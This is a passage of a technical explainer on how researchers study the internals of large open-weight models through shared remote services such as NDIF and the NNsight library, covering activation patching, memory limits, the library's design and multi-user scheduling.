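# Shared remote infrastructure for research on the internals of large open models

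## Why the internals of large open models are hard to study

A large language model is a neural network that computes which fragment of text is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters (also called weights), billions of numbers set during training. For each prompt, the network uses these parameters to compute intermediate numbers, called activations, that lead to the output. Interpretability researchers try to explain the output by working out what information the activations carry and which of them the answer depends on. This requires access to the model's internals, which in practice usually means using an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters they can download, whatever its licence.

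Researchers can easily download the parameters of large open models, but running the largest ones takes more GPU memory than most university groups have. A few projects therefore let researchers share hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US service with funding from the National Science Foundation, hosts models centrally and runs experiments that researchers write in a Python library called NNsight. Petals splits a single model across volunteers' machines.

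### One experiment, step by step

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta, continues "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) uses this pair to teach interpretability to beginners, and it serves well as a running example. A researcher might ask where, between input and output, the network gets from the landmark to the city.

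The model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" is split into four tokens, the last of which is "um". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. The vector that a layer outputs for a token is called a hidden state. When updating a token's vector, a layer can use earlier tokens but not later ones, so "um" is the first position where the whole name "Colosseum" is available. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

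The simplest way to read a hidden state is to apply that last matrix to it early, at some middle layer, and see which tokens score highest. This is called the logit lens, and it helps because a person can't interpret the raw vector. Lincroft and colleagues show that at layer 20 of the Eiffel Tower run, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the hidden state at "Tower". Information about the location is therefore present by that layer, but the model may not use it, because later layers could overwrite or ignore it.

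To find out, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Any such change during a run is an intervention, and the kind that fits this question is activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt (the source) and save the hidden state for "Tower" at layer 20.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt (the target) untouched, and confirm that it gives "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 overwrite the hidden state for "um" with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.

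In this case the output changes to "Paris". The effect is often partial, with a result between those of the two unpatched runs, so the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) tracks the scores of both "Paris" and "Rome" and not just the top-scoring word. The source prompt also determines what the patch locates. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the network represents the language, while patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the part that selects which fact about the Colosseum to recall.

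A single successful patch shows only that, for one pair of prompts, the hidden state at one layer and position was enough to change the answer. The same information may also be present elsewhere in the model, and another pair of landmarks may behave differently. Researchers therefore repeat the patch across layers, positions and many prompt pairs. The Colosseum prompt has ten tokens and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model of the same family, has 126 layers, so patching every layer and position once takes 1,260 runs for one pair of prompts.

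Gradients offer a shortcut. Let m be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The gradient of m with respect to a hidden state h tells how much m would change if each number in h changed slightly, and one backward pass, from the output towards the input, yields it for every layer and position together. The effect of a patch is then approximately

(h_source − h_target) · ∂m/∂h

where the gradient comes from the target run. Two forward passes and one backward pass now stand in for the 1,260 runs. The estimate treats the network as a straight line around the current activation, so it can be badly off for a large change, and a careful researcher would confirm the most promising sites with real patches. This method is attribution patching, and Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, include code for it among their examples of what a research service must be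 able to run.

### What a text interface leaves out

Most people use large models through an API, a programming interface that accepts text and returns text. It supports none of the operations above. The hidden state for "um" exists briefly on the provider's GPUs, but the software discards it without returning it. Patching requires writing to the network partway through a run, but the API accepts input only at the start. Gradients require a backward pass, which text generation doesn't need. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which helps researchers measure effects on the output but doesn't let them intervene inside the network.

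Asking a model about itself is no substitute for access to its internals. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out that the probabilities a model states in text are not guaranteed to match those it computed. Mechanistic research studies a model's internal computation rather than its behaviour. They conclude that closed models cannot support this research and that open-weight models can support it only sometimes, because some questions also require the training data or training code.

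*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists among the field's limitations that concerns about powerful frontier models motivate much of the research, yet companies often keep those models' parameters private. Shared remote services don't directly address this limitation, but they do address the more tractable problem that few people can run large models whose parameters are public. A commercial text API to an open-weight model doesn't solve this problem, because it hides the activations just as an API to a closed model does.

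### The memory arithmetic

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the usual 16-bit precision, the weights alone take

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 810 GB.

The weights of Llama 3 405B take up about 810 GB at 16-bit precision. An Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least eleven GPUs. Clusters commonly group these GPUs in machines of eight, so in practice the model needs two machines, or sixteen GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used this setup because the model did not fit on one eight-GPU machine at this precision.

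Running a model also takes more memory than its weights occupy, because the activations need memory too. A backward pass needs still more, because the software must keep activations from the forward pass until it has used them. The extra amount depends on the method. *Context is Key* (2024), a forecasting benchmark, tested a technique that requires loading the weights. The experiments used eight H100s for Llama 3 70B, although two can hold the model's 140 GB of weights. For the 405B model, the technique needed more than 24 H100s to process one test item, so that model had to be left out. Interpretability experiments face the same problem.

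Storing the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at lower precision, with one byte per parameter, shrinks them to 405 GB, which fits on one machine. But the rounding also changes the activations, so the researcher is studying a slightly different network. The difference probably does not matter for many questions, but researchers have to check.

University groups seem to reach a practical limit at around 100 billion parameters. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, writes that beyond this size, hardware and engineering demands put research out of reach of most academics. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues place the jump in difficulty above 70 billion, even for laboratories with high-end GPUs. Both judgements come from people building a service to meet this need, so they warrant some caution, but memory requirements support them, since models of a trillion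 parameters need several terabytes.

### When the model no longer fits on one GPU

A group that obtains sixteen GPUs still has to rewrite its experiment. On one GPU, the Colosseum patch is a single line of code inside a hook, a function that PyTorch (the Python library behind most of these models) calls whenever a chosen layer runs. The line replaces the output of layer 20 at the position of "um".

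With a large model, researchers can't assume that a layer's whole output is in one place. Under tensor parallelism, engineers split each layer's matrices over several GPUs, so each GPU holds only part of the layer's parameters, called a shard. Code that reads an activation may get only a fragment of it. The code then has to gather the fragments, change the full vector, and return the pieces to the GPUs so that they can continue in sync.

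Links between machines are slower than links inside one. Meta therefore used a different method, pipeline parallelism, to divide the 405B model across its two machines. This method places successive groups of layers on different hardware, so layer 20 can be on one machine while the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" appear on the other. A gradient then has to travel back from the second machine to the first. These details are unrelated to how the network recalls a city, but a mistake in handling them can corrupt the result.

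Experiments on large models are also harder for other groups to reproduce. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues observe that researchers have traditionally written their experiments into a particular implementation of a network. This is merely untidy when the model is small, but when it is spread over two machines, anyone who wants to reproduce the experiment must first reproduce the deployment.

### How far research lagged behind the models

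If large models are this hard to work with, published studies should tend to use small ones. To check this, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research. They removed surveys, tutorials, library reports and other papers without model experiments, papers that studied only closed, custom or non-transformer models, and everything from before 2019. That left 184 papers. For each, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%.

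Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model scoring 40% or better, although much more capable open-weight models became available in that period. In 2019–2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures stop in 2024, partway through the large-model era, and the method has weaknesses. All the papers come from the reference list of one survey, so its authors' preferences shaped the sample. MMLU only approximates capability, and for some older models that had no score, the team estimated one from models of similar size. The count also records only the largest model in each paper, which overstates the capability of the models studied, if anything, since many experiments probably used smaller ones.

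It is harder to tell why researchers chose small models. A small model may be all the budget allows, it may be easier to take apart, or earlier work may have used it, which makes comparison convenient. The survey cannot separate these motives, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues claim only that infrastructure may be part of the explanation, which seems right. The memory arithmetic is better evidence than the survey that a barrier exists, but the survey better shows that researchers were in fact working with models well below the size where memory becomes a barrier.

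Nobody appears to have repeated the count for interpretability papers with later data. The closest study is *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which covers all sciences. It traced 1,629 foundation models (large pretrained models that others adapt and reuse) through about 522,000 papers, using a language model to classify whether each paper had used a model or only cited it. In 2015, the average model that scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average model being built. By 2024, the average new model was instead 6.9 times larger than the average adopted one. Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted that year had under a billion parameters.

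This is a different population, so the 6.9 and the 10.3 are not directly comparable. Vision models account for 62% of the use that Trišović and colleagues found, and most of these scientists wanted to use the models as tools rather than study them. The data also end in 2024. Still, the study shows that the lag was general. Trišović and colleagues, too, consider cost and technical difficulty a plausible cause without having tested it.

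Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, that methods for explaining the internals of models have lagged behind what the models can do, and that the gap may widen as models grow. They mean a gap in understanding, and they give no figures for the size of the models that researchers study.

### Three ways to get at a large model

A researcher who wants to run the Colosseum patch on a 405-billion-parameter model has three broad options, which differ in who loads the weights and where the patch takes place.

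The traditional way to get hardware for this research is exclusive allocation. A computing cluster reserves GPUs for one user, who loads the model and runs whatever code the experiment requires. This gives the user the most freedom but also leaves them with all the engineering. It is wasteful when many groups study the same model. Ten groups working on Llama 3.1 405B at once tie up 160 GPUs to hold ten identical sets of weights, and much of that hardware sits idle while people write code or look at plots.

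With a central service such as NDIF, the operator loads the model once and keeps it running. The researcher writes the experiment on a laptop and sends a description of it to the service, which applies the patch where the model is running and returns only the numbers requested, such as the scores for two words. Sixteen GPUs can then serve all ten groups. However, the groups can use only the models the operator chooses, and they may have to wait for one another's experiments to finish. The operator also has to make sure that one user's intervention never affects another's results.

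Petals runs a model without a central operator by splitting its layers across a swarm of volunteers' machines, which pass hidden states to one another over the internet. To patch layer 20, a researcher retrieves the hidden states at that layer, edits them locally, and sends them back to the swarm to run through the remaining layers. No single institution has to pay for sixteen GPUs, but each such intervention adds a round trip over the network.

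## NNsight: how an experiment is described and sent to a remote model

Researchers write experiments for NDIF in NNsight, an open-source library that extends PyTorch, so the code looks much like what they would write for a model on their own GPU. The same code also runs on a local model, which lets them debug an experiment on a small model before running it on a large remote one.

NNsight's published design recorded an experiment as a graph of operations and sent that graph to the server. Since version 0.5, the library has instead captured the researcher's Python code and run it alongside the model. Researchers write almost the same code for both designs, so one example covers both.

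### The Louvre experiment in code

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate the library with a close relative of the Colosseum patch. Llama 3.1 8B completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". The patch copies one hidden state from a Colosseum prompt into the Louvre prompt at layer 5, and the answer becomes "Rome". Apart from a few variable names, their code is this:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel
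lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")

prompts = ["The Colosseum is located in the city of",
           "The Louvre is located in the city of"]
colosseum_end, louvre_end = 5, 6
layer = lm.model.layers[5]

with lm.trace(prompts):
    layer.output[0][1, louvre_end, :] = layer.output[0][0, colosseum_end, :]
    output = lm.output.save()

best = output["logits"][-1, -1].argmax()
print(lm.tokenizer.decode(best))
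```

`LanguageModel` is NNsight's class for text models from Hugging Face, the site where most researchers download open-weight models. The list `prompts` holds both sentences as a batch, so the model processes them in one pass, with the Colosseum in row 0 and the Louvre in row 1. The next line gives the position of the last token of each landmark's name. `layer` refers to layer 5, the sixth layer, because Python counts from zero.

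The `with` line opens a trace block, and the indented lines below it are the experiment. The first is the patch, which copies the vector at the end of "Colosseum" over the vector at the end of "Louvre". Item 0 of `layer.output` is the hidden states, and the three indices in the second pair of brackets select a row, a token and all 4,096 numbers of the vector. The second indented line saves the model's final output. After the block, ordinary Python picks the highest-scoring next token for the last prompt and prints it.

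This batch doesn't include an unmodified run of the Louvre prompt. A researcher who first wants to confirm that the model answers "Paris" has to run that prompt separately or add it to the batch as a third row.

To run the experiment on NDIF, the researcher registers an API key and changes the `with` line to `lm.trace(prompts, remote=True)`. No other code needs to change, provided NDIF hosts the model.

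The same patch with plain PyTorch hooks takes a few more lines, because the researcher has to write a function, attach it to the layer, run the model and detach the function again. In another example, which sets three neurons in layer 16 to a high value so that the model outputs "lie" instead of "truth", Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues count six lines with hooks and three with NNsight. A bigger problem than the few extra lines is that a hook has to run in the same Python process as the model, so researchers can't use one when the model is on somebody else's machine.

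### Recording operations instead of running them

A laptop cannot hold Llama 3.1 405B, so in the published design `lm.model.layers[5]` refers to part of a "meta" copy of the model. This copy has the model's full structure, but in place of the weights it has placeholders that give only their shape and number format. NNsight can build it from the model's configuration file alone, and loads real weights only when the experiment runs locally.

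NNsight wraps every module of this copy (a module is a PyTorch building block, such as a layer). When the researcher reads `layer.output` inside the trace block, the model has not run yet, so the wrapper returns a proxy, a stand-in for the future value. Each operation on a proxy, such as indexing it or adding to it, produces another proxy and adds one entry to a record. NNsight does this by replacing the Python methods behind those operations with versions that write to the record. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that NNsight covers all 217 basic PyTorch tensor operations.

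For the Louvre patch, the record amounts to a short list:

1. Take the hidden states that layer 5 outputs.
2. Select the Colosseum row at position 5.
3. Write that vector into the Louvre row.
4. Take the model's final output and keep it.

The model runs when Python leaves the trace block. In a local run, NNsight attaches hooks to the modules named in the record, starts the model, executes each part of the record when its module runs, and removes the hooks. In a remote run, NNsight converts the record to JSON, a plain-text format, and sends it to NDIF, where the server executes it on a copy of the model that is already loaded. The record refers to layer 5 rather than to the GPUs that hold its shards, so the researcher doesn't have to write code to gather and redistribute those shards.

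To limit memory use, NNsight deletes each intermediate value as soon as no later operation needs it. Calling `.save()` on a value marks it as permanently needed, so NNsight keeps it until the end of the run. In a remote run, only saved values are sent back to the laptop, so saving less reduces the amount of data sent. The listing above saves a score for every word in the vocabulary at every position of both prompts, about three million numbers. Moving the `argmax` inside the block and saving its result would return a single number.

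In a post on the PyTorch developer forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, the NNsight team compares NNsight with Penzai, a Google DeepMind toolkit with similar aims, and says it considered an interface like Penzai's before settling on `with` blocks.

### The intervention graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the record an intervention graph. Its definition starts from the model's own computation graph:

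C = (V, A, E), with E ⊆ (V × A) ∪ (A × V)

V is the set of variable nodes, which are values such as hidden states. A is the set of apply nodes, which are operations on those values and correspond to PyTorch modules in NNsight. E is the set of directed edges, which run from a value to an operation or from an operation to a value. An operation can take many values and yields one, and each value comes from one operation but can feed many. The graph has no cycles.

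A single edit by the user is an intervention:

I = {C′, G, S}, with G ⊆ V × A′ and S ⊆ V′ × A

C′ = (V′, A′, E′) is a small graph of the user's own operations. The edges in G, called getters, carry values from the model into those operations, and the edges in S, called setters, carry results back into the model. The intervention graph is the union of all the user's small graphs, and interleaving means attaching it to the model's graph.

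In the Louvre experiment, a getter runs from v₅, the output of layer 5, to the user's copying operation, which produces v′, the same hidden states with one vector replaced. A setter then runs from v′ to a₆ (layer 6), so that layer and everything after it compute on the patched hidden states. Saving the final output is a separate intervention with one getter and no setter.

An intervention graph is valid only if it creates no cycle. For every getter (v, a′) and setter (v′, a), the model must contain no directed path from a to v, and the user's operations must contain none from v′ to a′.

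Suppose a researcher wants to take the Colosseum's hidden state at layer 20 and write it into the Louvre prompt at layer 5, all in one pass. The getter starts at v₂₀ and the setter ends at a₆. But the model already contains the path a₆ → v₆ → a₇ → … → v₂₀, so the two new edges close a loop:

v₂₀ → a′ → v′ → a₆ → … → v₂₀

A single pass cannot insert the Colosseum prompt's layer 20 state into the Louvre prompt at layer 6, because layer 6 would need a value that doesn't exist until layer 6 has finished. The Colosseum prompt's values never depend on the Louvre prompt's, but the model processes the batch as one tensor, so layer 20 has no output for either prompt until both have passed through layer 6. The researcher needs two passes, one to collect the state and another to insert it.

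The rule has to apply to each intervention separately, because applying it to the whole graph would forbid the Louvre experiment, which writes into layer 6 and then reads the final output further down the same path.

### Several passes in one request

Two separate remote requests would do the job, but the first would send the hidden state to the laptop only for the second to send it back, and each would wait its turn in the queue. A session avoids this by bundling several trace blocks into one request. The form below follows NDIF's *llms.md*, a long guide to the library written for AI coding agents:

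```python
with lm.session(remote=True):
    with lm.trace("The Colosseum is located in the city of"):
        state = lm.model.layers[20].output[0][:, colosseum_end, :]

    with lm.trace("The Louvre is located in the city of"):
        lm.model.layers[5].output[0][:, louvre_end, :] = state
        answer = lm.lm_head.output[0][-1].argmax(dim=-1).save()
```

Only the session sets `remote=True`. The variable `state` doesn't need `.save()` because it stays on the server between the first pass and the second. The server returns `answer`, a single number that identifies a token. The prompts no longer share a batch, so the researcher has to recount the token positions in each one.

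Sessions matter most for training, where each pass depends on the result of the one before. Remote training loops were introduced in version 0.3, released in August 2024 (NDIF, *Changelog*, 2024). In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a linear probe, which is a single matrix, is trained to predict the output of layer 1 in Llama 3.1 405B from the output of layer 0. The toy dataset has five words, split into three batches of at most two, and the loop goes through them 50 times. A single request therefore runs 150 forward passes, each followed by an update to the probe.

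Another example trains a LoRA adapter, a cheap way to change a model's behaviour without touching its weights. The adapter adds a small correction to the output of one module:

h = module(x) + x · W_A · W_B

If x has d numbers, W_A is a d × r matrix and W_B is r × d, with r very small. The example attaches an adapter with r = 4 to the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B, where d is 8,192, so training adjusts 2 × 8,192 × 4 = 65,536 parameters and leaves the model's own 70 billion unchanged. W_B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

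The model learns a deliberately trivial task, answering "Paris" to a blank prompt. For each batch of ten prompts, the loop runs the model with the adapter in place, measures how far the prediction is from "Paris", runs a backward pass and updates the adapter's two matrices. The server creates the matrices, keeps them throughout the loop and then sends them to the researcher, who can use them on a local copy of the model or send them back for a later experiment.

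### Gradients

In the published design, reading `.grad` on a proxy adds an entry to the graph that captures the gradient when the backward pass reaches that value. The researcher can then save or change the gradient. One example sets the gradient to zero at one layer and doubles it at another.

Newer versions put the backward pass in a block of its own. Attribution patching needs the gradient of m, the difference between two words' scores. In the syntax of NDIF's *nnsight*, the package page for version 0.8.4, that would look roughly like this for the Louvre prompt, where `rome` and `paris` are the two words' numbers in the vocabulary:

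```python
with model.trace("The Louvre is located in the city of"):
    h = model.model.layers[5].output
    scores = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    m = scores[rome] - scores[paris]
    with m.backward():
        g = h.grad.save()
```

The inner block allows access only to gradients, so the researcher has to collect any activations before it opens. Gradients also arrive in reverse order, so a researcher who wants them at layers 5 and 20 must ask for layer 20 first.

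### Checking shapes before sending

A shape error that shows up in seconds on a laptop may not show up on a shared service until the researcher has waited in a queue. NNsight can therefore test an experiment beforehand with fake tensors, a PyTorch feature that tracks the shape and type of each value without computing its contents. In the published version, the library could test each operation this way as it was added to the graph. Later versions offer a `scan` block, which looks like a trace block but doesn't run the full model.

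The probe example shows why this is useful. Its code builds a probe for vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of the 8B model, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the width of a hidden state in Llama 3.1 405B as 16,384. As printed, the code would fail at the first multiplication. Scanning layer 0 beforehand would show the correct width.

A scan doesn't check whether an operation makes sense, though. The Louvre listing gives the last tokens of the two names as positions 5 and 6. The paper's PyTorch version of the same patch pads the shorter prompt on the left, so both prompts end at the same position. Both also end in " is located in the city of", so the two names must end at the same position too. The 6 looks like an off-by-one error, in which case the code writes the Colosseum's hidden state over "is" instead of the end of "Louvre". Position 6 exists and holds a vector of the right size,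 so the code would still pass a shape check.

### From a recorded graph to running code

In the graph design, Python had no real values while it was recording, so an ordinary `if` could not test an activation. Python's own loops and print statements would run on the laptop during the recording, not on the server during the experiment. To work around these limits, the published LoRA code loops with a special `session.iter`, and the published probe code imports NNsight's own versions of `list` and `log`.

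Current versions have dropped the proxies. The package page for version 0.6.2, NDIF's *nnsight*, describes the new mechanism, which for the Louvre patch goes as follows:

1. When Python reaches the `with` line, NNsight reads the source code of the block and skips over it, so the code doesn't run where it stands.
2. NNsight runs that code in a worker thread, a second line of execution beside the model's own.
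3. When the code asks for `layer.output`, the thread pauses until the model has computed layer 5. A PyTorch hook then hands over the real tensor.
4. The model pauses in turn while the code copies the vector. It continues with the patched tensor once the code asks for another value or finishes.

The guide for coding agents states that values inside the block are real tensors, not proxies. It lists ordinary `if` statements as a feature of version 0.5 and later. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) lists version 0.5.6 in September 2025, so the change had happened by then. The same release notes list an option, added in December 2025, to cache a trace's source code, which makes sense only if the library works from source code. The project's web page for the paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues still says that the system stores and executes experiments as intervention graphs, which describes the published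 system but not the current library.

Version 0.8.4, from November 2026, keeps the newer approach. NDIF describes a block as ordinary Python that NNsight interleaves with the model's forward pass. Reading `.output` gives the real tensor once the model reaches that point, and assigning to `.output` replaces the tensor with the researcher's value. The main class in the examples is now `TransformersModel`.

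Remote runs appear to work the same way, with the researcher's code running on NDIF's machines. A `print` inside a remote block executes there, and its text comes back as a log message. The laptop displays the job's status (received, queued, dispatched to the model, running or completed). A researcher who doesn't want to wait can submit the job, keep its identifier and ask for the result later. The result is a set of saved values labelled with their variable names.

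This makes the library easier to use, since a researcher can print a shape or branch on an activation without learning special commands. It also lets NNsight access values computed inside a module. PyTorch hooks expose only a module's inputs and outputs, but a newer feature called `.source` rewrites the module's code so that the researcher can read or change the result of each function call inside it, such as the step that computes attention.

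Captured code also has drawbacks compared with a graph in JSON. The graph is a finished list of known operations, which researchers can store, compare and inspect without running anything. Captured code presumably depends more on which versions of Python and its libraries the remote machine has installed. It is also riskier for an operator to accept, because a Python program can do much more than tensor arithmetic.

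The other drawback is a stricter rule about order. In the published design, NNsight ran each part of the graph when the corresponding module fired, so the order of two independent reads in the researcher's code should rarely have mattered. Now the code runs from top to bottom during the model's forward pass and can't access a layer that has already run. Copying from layer 20 to layer 5 in one pass is still impossible, but reading layer 20 and then layer 5 also fails, even though the two reads create no cycle in the graph.

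A researcher can still pass a list of prompts, as in the Louvre code, but can now also give each prompt its own `invoke` block within the trace, where the code can access only that prompt's activations. NNsight runs each block in a separate thread, one at a time. For activation patching, the Colosseum block must read its hidden state before the Louvre block can write it at the same layer. The researcher enforces this order with a barrier, a line in both blocks at which each waits for the other.

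### What goes wrong, and how it shows

NDIF gives over a good part of its guide to common mistakes. The ones most likely to affect a patching experiment are these:

| Mistake | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|
| Leaving out `.save()` | The value is gone after the block ends |
| Reading layer 20 before layer 5 in one pass | `OutOfOrderError`, or a run that hangs |
| Sharing a hidden state between two `invoke` blocks at the same layer without a barrier | `NameError`, because the variable doesn't exist yet |
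| Placing code after an open-ended loop over generated tokens | A warning, then a `NameError` when later code needs the missing result |
| Adding results to a list created outside a remote block | An empty list and no error |
| Saving a hidden state and then editing it in place | Two identical "before" and "after" values and no error |

Most of these errors stop the experiment or leave an obvious gap. A loop over every generated token is an exception. It cannot detect when generation has finished, so it keeps waiting for another token, and NNsight skips any code after the loop in the block. Setting a fixed number of steps solves the problem.

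The last mistake in the table is more dangerous because its result can look like a finding. `.save()` keeps a reference to a tensor, not a copy. If the researcher saves the Louvre's hidden state, patches it in place and saves it again, both variables point to the same patched tensor. Their difference is exactly zero, so someone might conclude that the patch did nothing. Calling `.clone()` on the first value before saving it prevents this.

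When code fails, NNsight translates the line numbers in the error message back to the researcher's original file, since the code no longer runs where it was written. It also preserves the type of the error, so a request for layer 100 of a 12-layer model still produces an ordinary "list index out of range" at the right line. A debug setting also shows the library's internal steps.

Old code can also behave differently under a new version. NDIF notes that with version 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returns a bundle whose item 0 is the hidden states, so researchers write `output[0]`. With version 0.8.4, the same layer returns the hidden states directly, and `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. The line that patches the Louvre uses three indices after `output[0]`, so it would fail with an error on such a layer. But a line that sets `output[0][:]` to zero would run without an error and zero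 the layer's output for only the first prompt instead of all of them. Anyone reproducing a published NNsight experiment therefore needs to know which version it used.

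## NDIF: how one hosted model serves many experiments

When a researcher runs a patch on Llama 3.1 405B with `remote=True`, NDIF's web front end, hosted on the New England Research Cloud, accepts the experiment and returns the results. The GPUs that hold the models are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Ray, an open-source Python framework for running one program across many machines, schedules the work.

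### The path of a request

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happens on the server. The laptop's side changed in January 2026, when Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) revised NNsight's code for remote runs, and an automated code reviewer drew a diagram of the new exchange. Taken together, they give this route:

1. NNsight packs and compresses the experiment. It opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that the server can send messages at any time, and posts the experiment to the front end, which returns a job identifier.
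2. The front end checks the researcher's API key, places the experiment in Ray's object store (memory that the cluster's programs share) and queues it.
3. A request service looks up which model the experiment needs and forwards it to the service that runs that model.
4. The model's first shard, shard 0, receives the experiment and passes a complete copy to every other shard.
5. Once all the shards have it, they run the model and the experiment together.
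6. Shard 0 collects the saved values, uploads them to a second object store in the front end, and sends a notice over the WebSocket with the address of the result.
7. The laptop downloads the result, decompresses it and restores the saved values.

The shards have to start together because they exchange data inside every layer, and each exchange needs all of them. Only shard 0 communicates with the researcher. The notice and the result travel separately, which makes sense because the notice is one short message and the result can be gigabytes of activations.

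This account of the server is based on the published design, which represented an experiment as a graph. Experiments are now represented as Python code, but the statuses a laptop displays during a run are still consistent with the same route.

The 2026 revision also lets the server pause an experiment, send part of it back to run on the researcher's laptop, and wait for the laptop to upload the values. This would help when a step needs something only the researcher's machine has, such as a private file, but each pause adds a round trip over the internet.

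### Whole tensors from a split model

NDIF loads a model before any request for it arrives. It builds a copy without weights, then reads in the weights piece by piece, converting each module to its split version as it goes. It limits how much unsplit data is in memory at once, so no single machine has to hold all 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B.

The experiment that turns "truth" into "lie" shows how code written for a whole model goes wrong on a split one. It sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to the value 10, and that layer has 14,336 such neurons. The 8B model fits on one GPU, but suppose an operator splits it over four:

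| GPU | Neurons it holds | Neuron to change | Position on that GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3,583 | 394 | 394 |
| 1 | 3,584 to 7,167 | 5490 | 1,906 |
| 2 | 7,168 to 10,751 | 8929 | 1,761 |
| 3 | 10,752 to 14,335 | none | none |

If each GPU ran the researcher's line on its own piece, the line would fail, because no piece has a position 5490. An experiment on neuron 394 alone would run without an error, but it would change four neurons (394, 3978, 7562 and 11146) instead of one, because every piece has a position 394.

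NDIF's solution relies on distributed tensors, a PyTorch type that combines one GPU's piece with a record of how the whole is laid out. When an experiment asks for a split activation:

1. NDIF notes the layout.
2. The GPUs exchange their pieces until each has all 14,336 values.
3. The researcher's operations run on the whole tensor.
4. Each GPU uses the noted layout to cut its own 3,584 values out of the edited tensor, and the model continues.

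Some activations don't need to be gathered. In the usual form of tensor parallelism, the GPUs add up their contributions at the end of a layer, so each GPU already has the complete hidden state. The split mostly affects values inside a layer, such as the outputs of neurons and attention heads.

### What gathering costs

Gathering takes memory and traffic between GPUs, and both grow with the length of the text. A layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 neurons. For the ten tokens of the Colosseum prompt, their values take about 1 MB at two bytes each, which is negligible. For 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens, they take

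32 × 1,000 × 53,248 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.4 GB.

The full 3.4 GB takes up 213 MB per GPU when split over sixteen GPUs, but after gathering, every GPU needs room for all of it. Weights already fill about 51 GB of each GPU's 80 GB of memory, so one gathered layer fits easily, but an experiment that kept several would soon run out of space. Some of the traffic also has to cross the slower link between the two machines.

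In the published design, NDIF gathers the whole tensor before the researcher's code selects anything from it, so an experiment that uses only three neurons still gathers all 53,248. Each shard also runs the full experiment. If a researcher trains a probe on the server, all sixteen shards presumably repeat the same training with identical results, and the extra GPUs don't make it faster. An experiment that adds random noise to a hidden state would need the same random seed on every GPU, because otherwise the shards would continue from different versions of that state.

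NDIF adds this overhead only at the modules that an experiment reads or changes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed complete experiments, not the exchange itself, so their figures don't show how much of a run is spent on gathering.

### Taking turns on one loaded model

In co-tenancy, several users' experiments share one loaded copy of a model. This suits interpretability research because the experiments are often short. *The Fabric*, NDIF's description of its service, contrasts the coarse-grained jobs of a conventional supercomputer with tasks that may last only a fraction of a second. Reserving sixteen GPUs and loading 810 GB of weights for such a short task would be wasteful.

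Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built sequential co-tenancy, in which the model stays in GPU memory and experiments use it one after another. Suppose user A sends the Louvre patch and user B sends the "truth" experiment a moment later. NDIF attaches A's operations to the model, runs the model, detaches the operations and returns the result. It then does the same for B, and neither user has to wait for the weights to load.

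B has to wait for A. The wait hardly matters if A's experiment is one forward pass, but a session is sent as a single request, so if A has sent a training loop of 150 passes, B's one pass presumably waits for all of them.

Taking turns also leaves much of the hardware's capacity unused. Each GPU has to read its 51 GB of weights from memory for every pass through Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so this takes about 15 milliseconds. For short prompts, it takes that long whether the batch has one prompt or three. When two users take turns, each GPU has to read its weights twice instead of once.

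### Sharing one forward pass

Parallel co-tenancy would put both users' prompts in one batch and read the weights once. Bau drew parallel requests in his 2024 sketch of NDIF, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain how they plan to do it. For each experiment, NNsight would record a batch group, which states which rows of the batch belong to that experiment. With A's and B's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the batch would look like this:

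| Row in the batch | User | Prompt | Row number in the user's code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | The Colosseum is located in the city of | 0 | none |
| 1 | A | The Louvre is located in the city of | 1 | layer 5: receives a vector from A's row 0 |
| 2 | B | The truth is the | 0 | layer 16: three neurons set to 10 |

A's batch group starts at row 0 and has two rows, and B's starts at row 2 and has one. When the model reaches layer 5, the server passes rows 0 and 1 to A's code, which copies the Colosseum vector into the Louvre prompt. At layer 16, the server passes row 2 to B's code. At the end, A receives the scores for rows 0 and 1, and B receives those for row 2.

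The slices are essential because of how researchers write their code. B's line is

```python
mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
```

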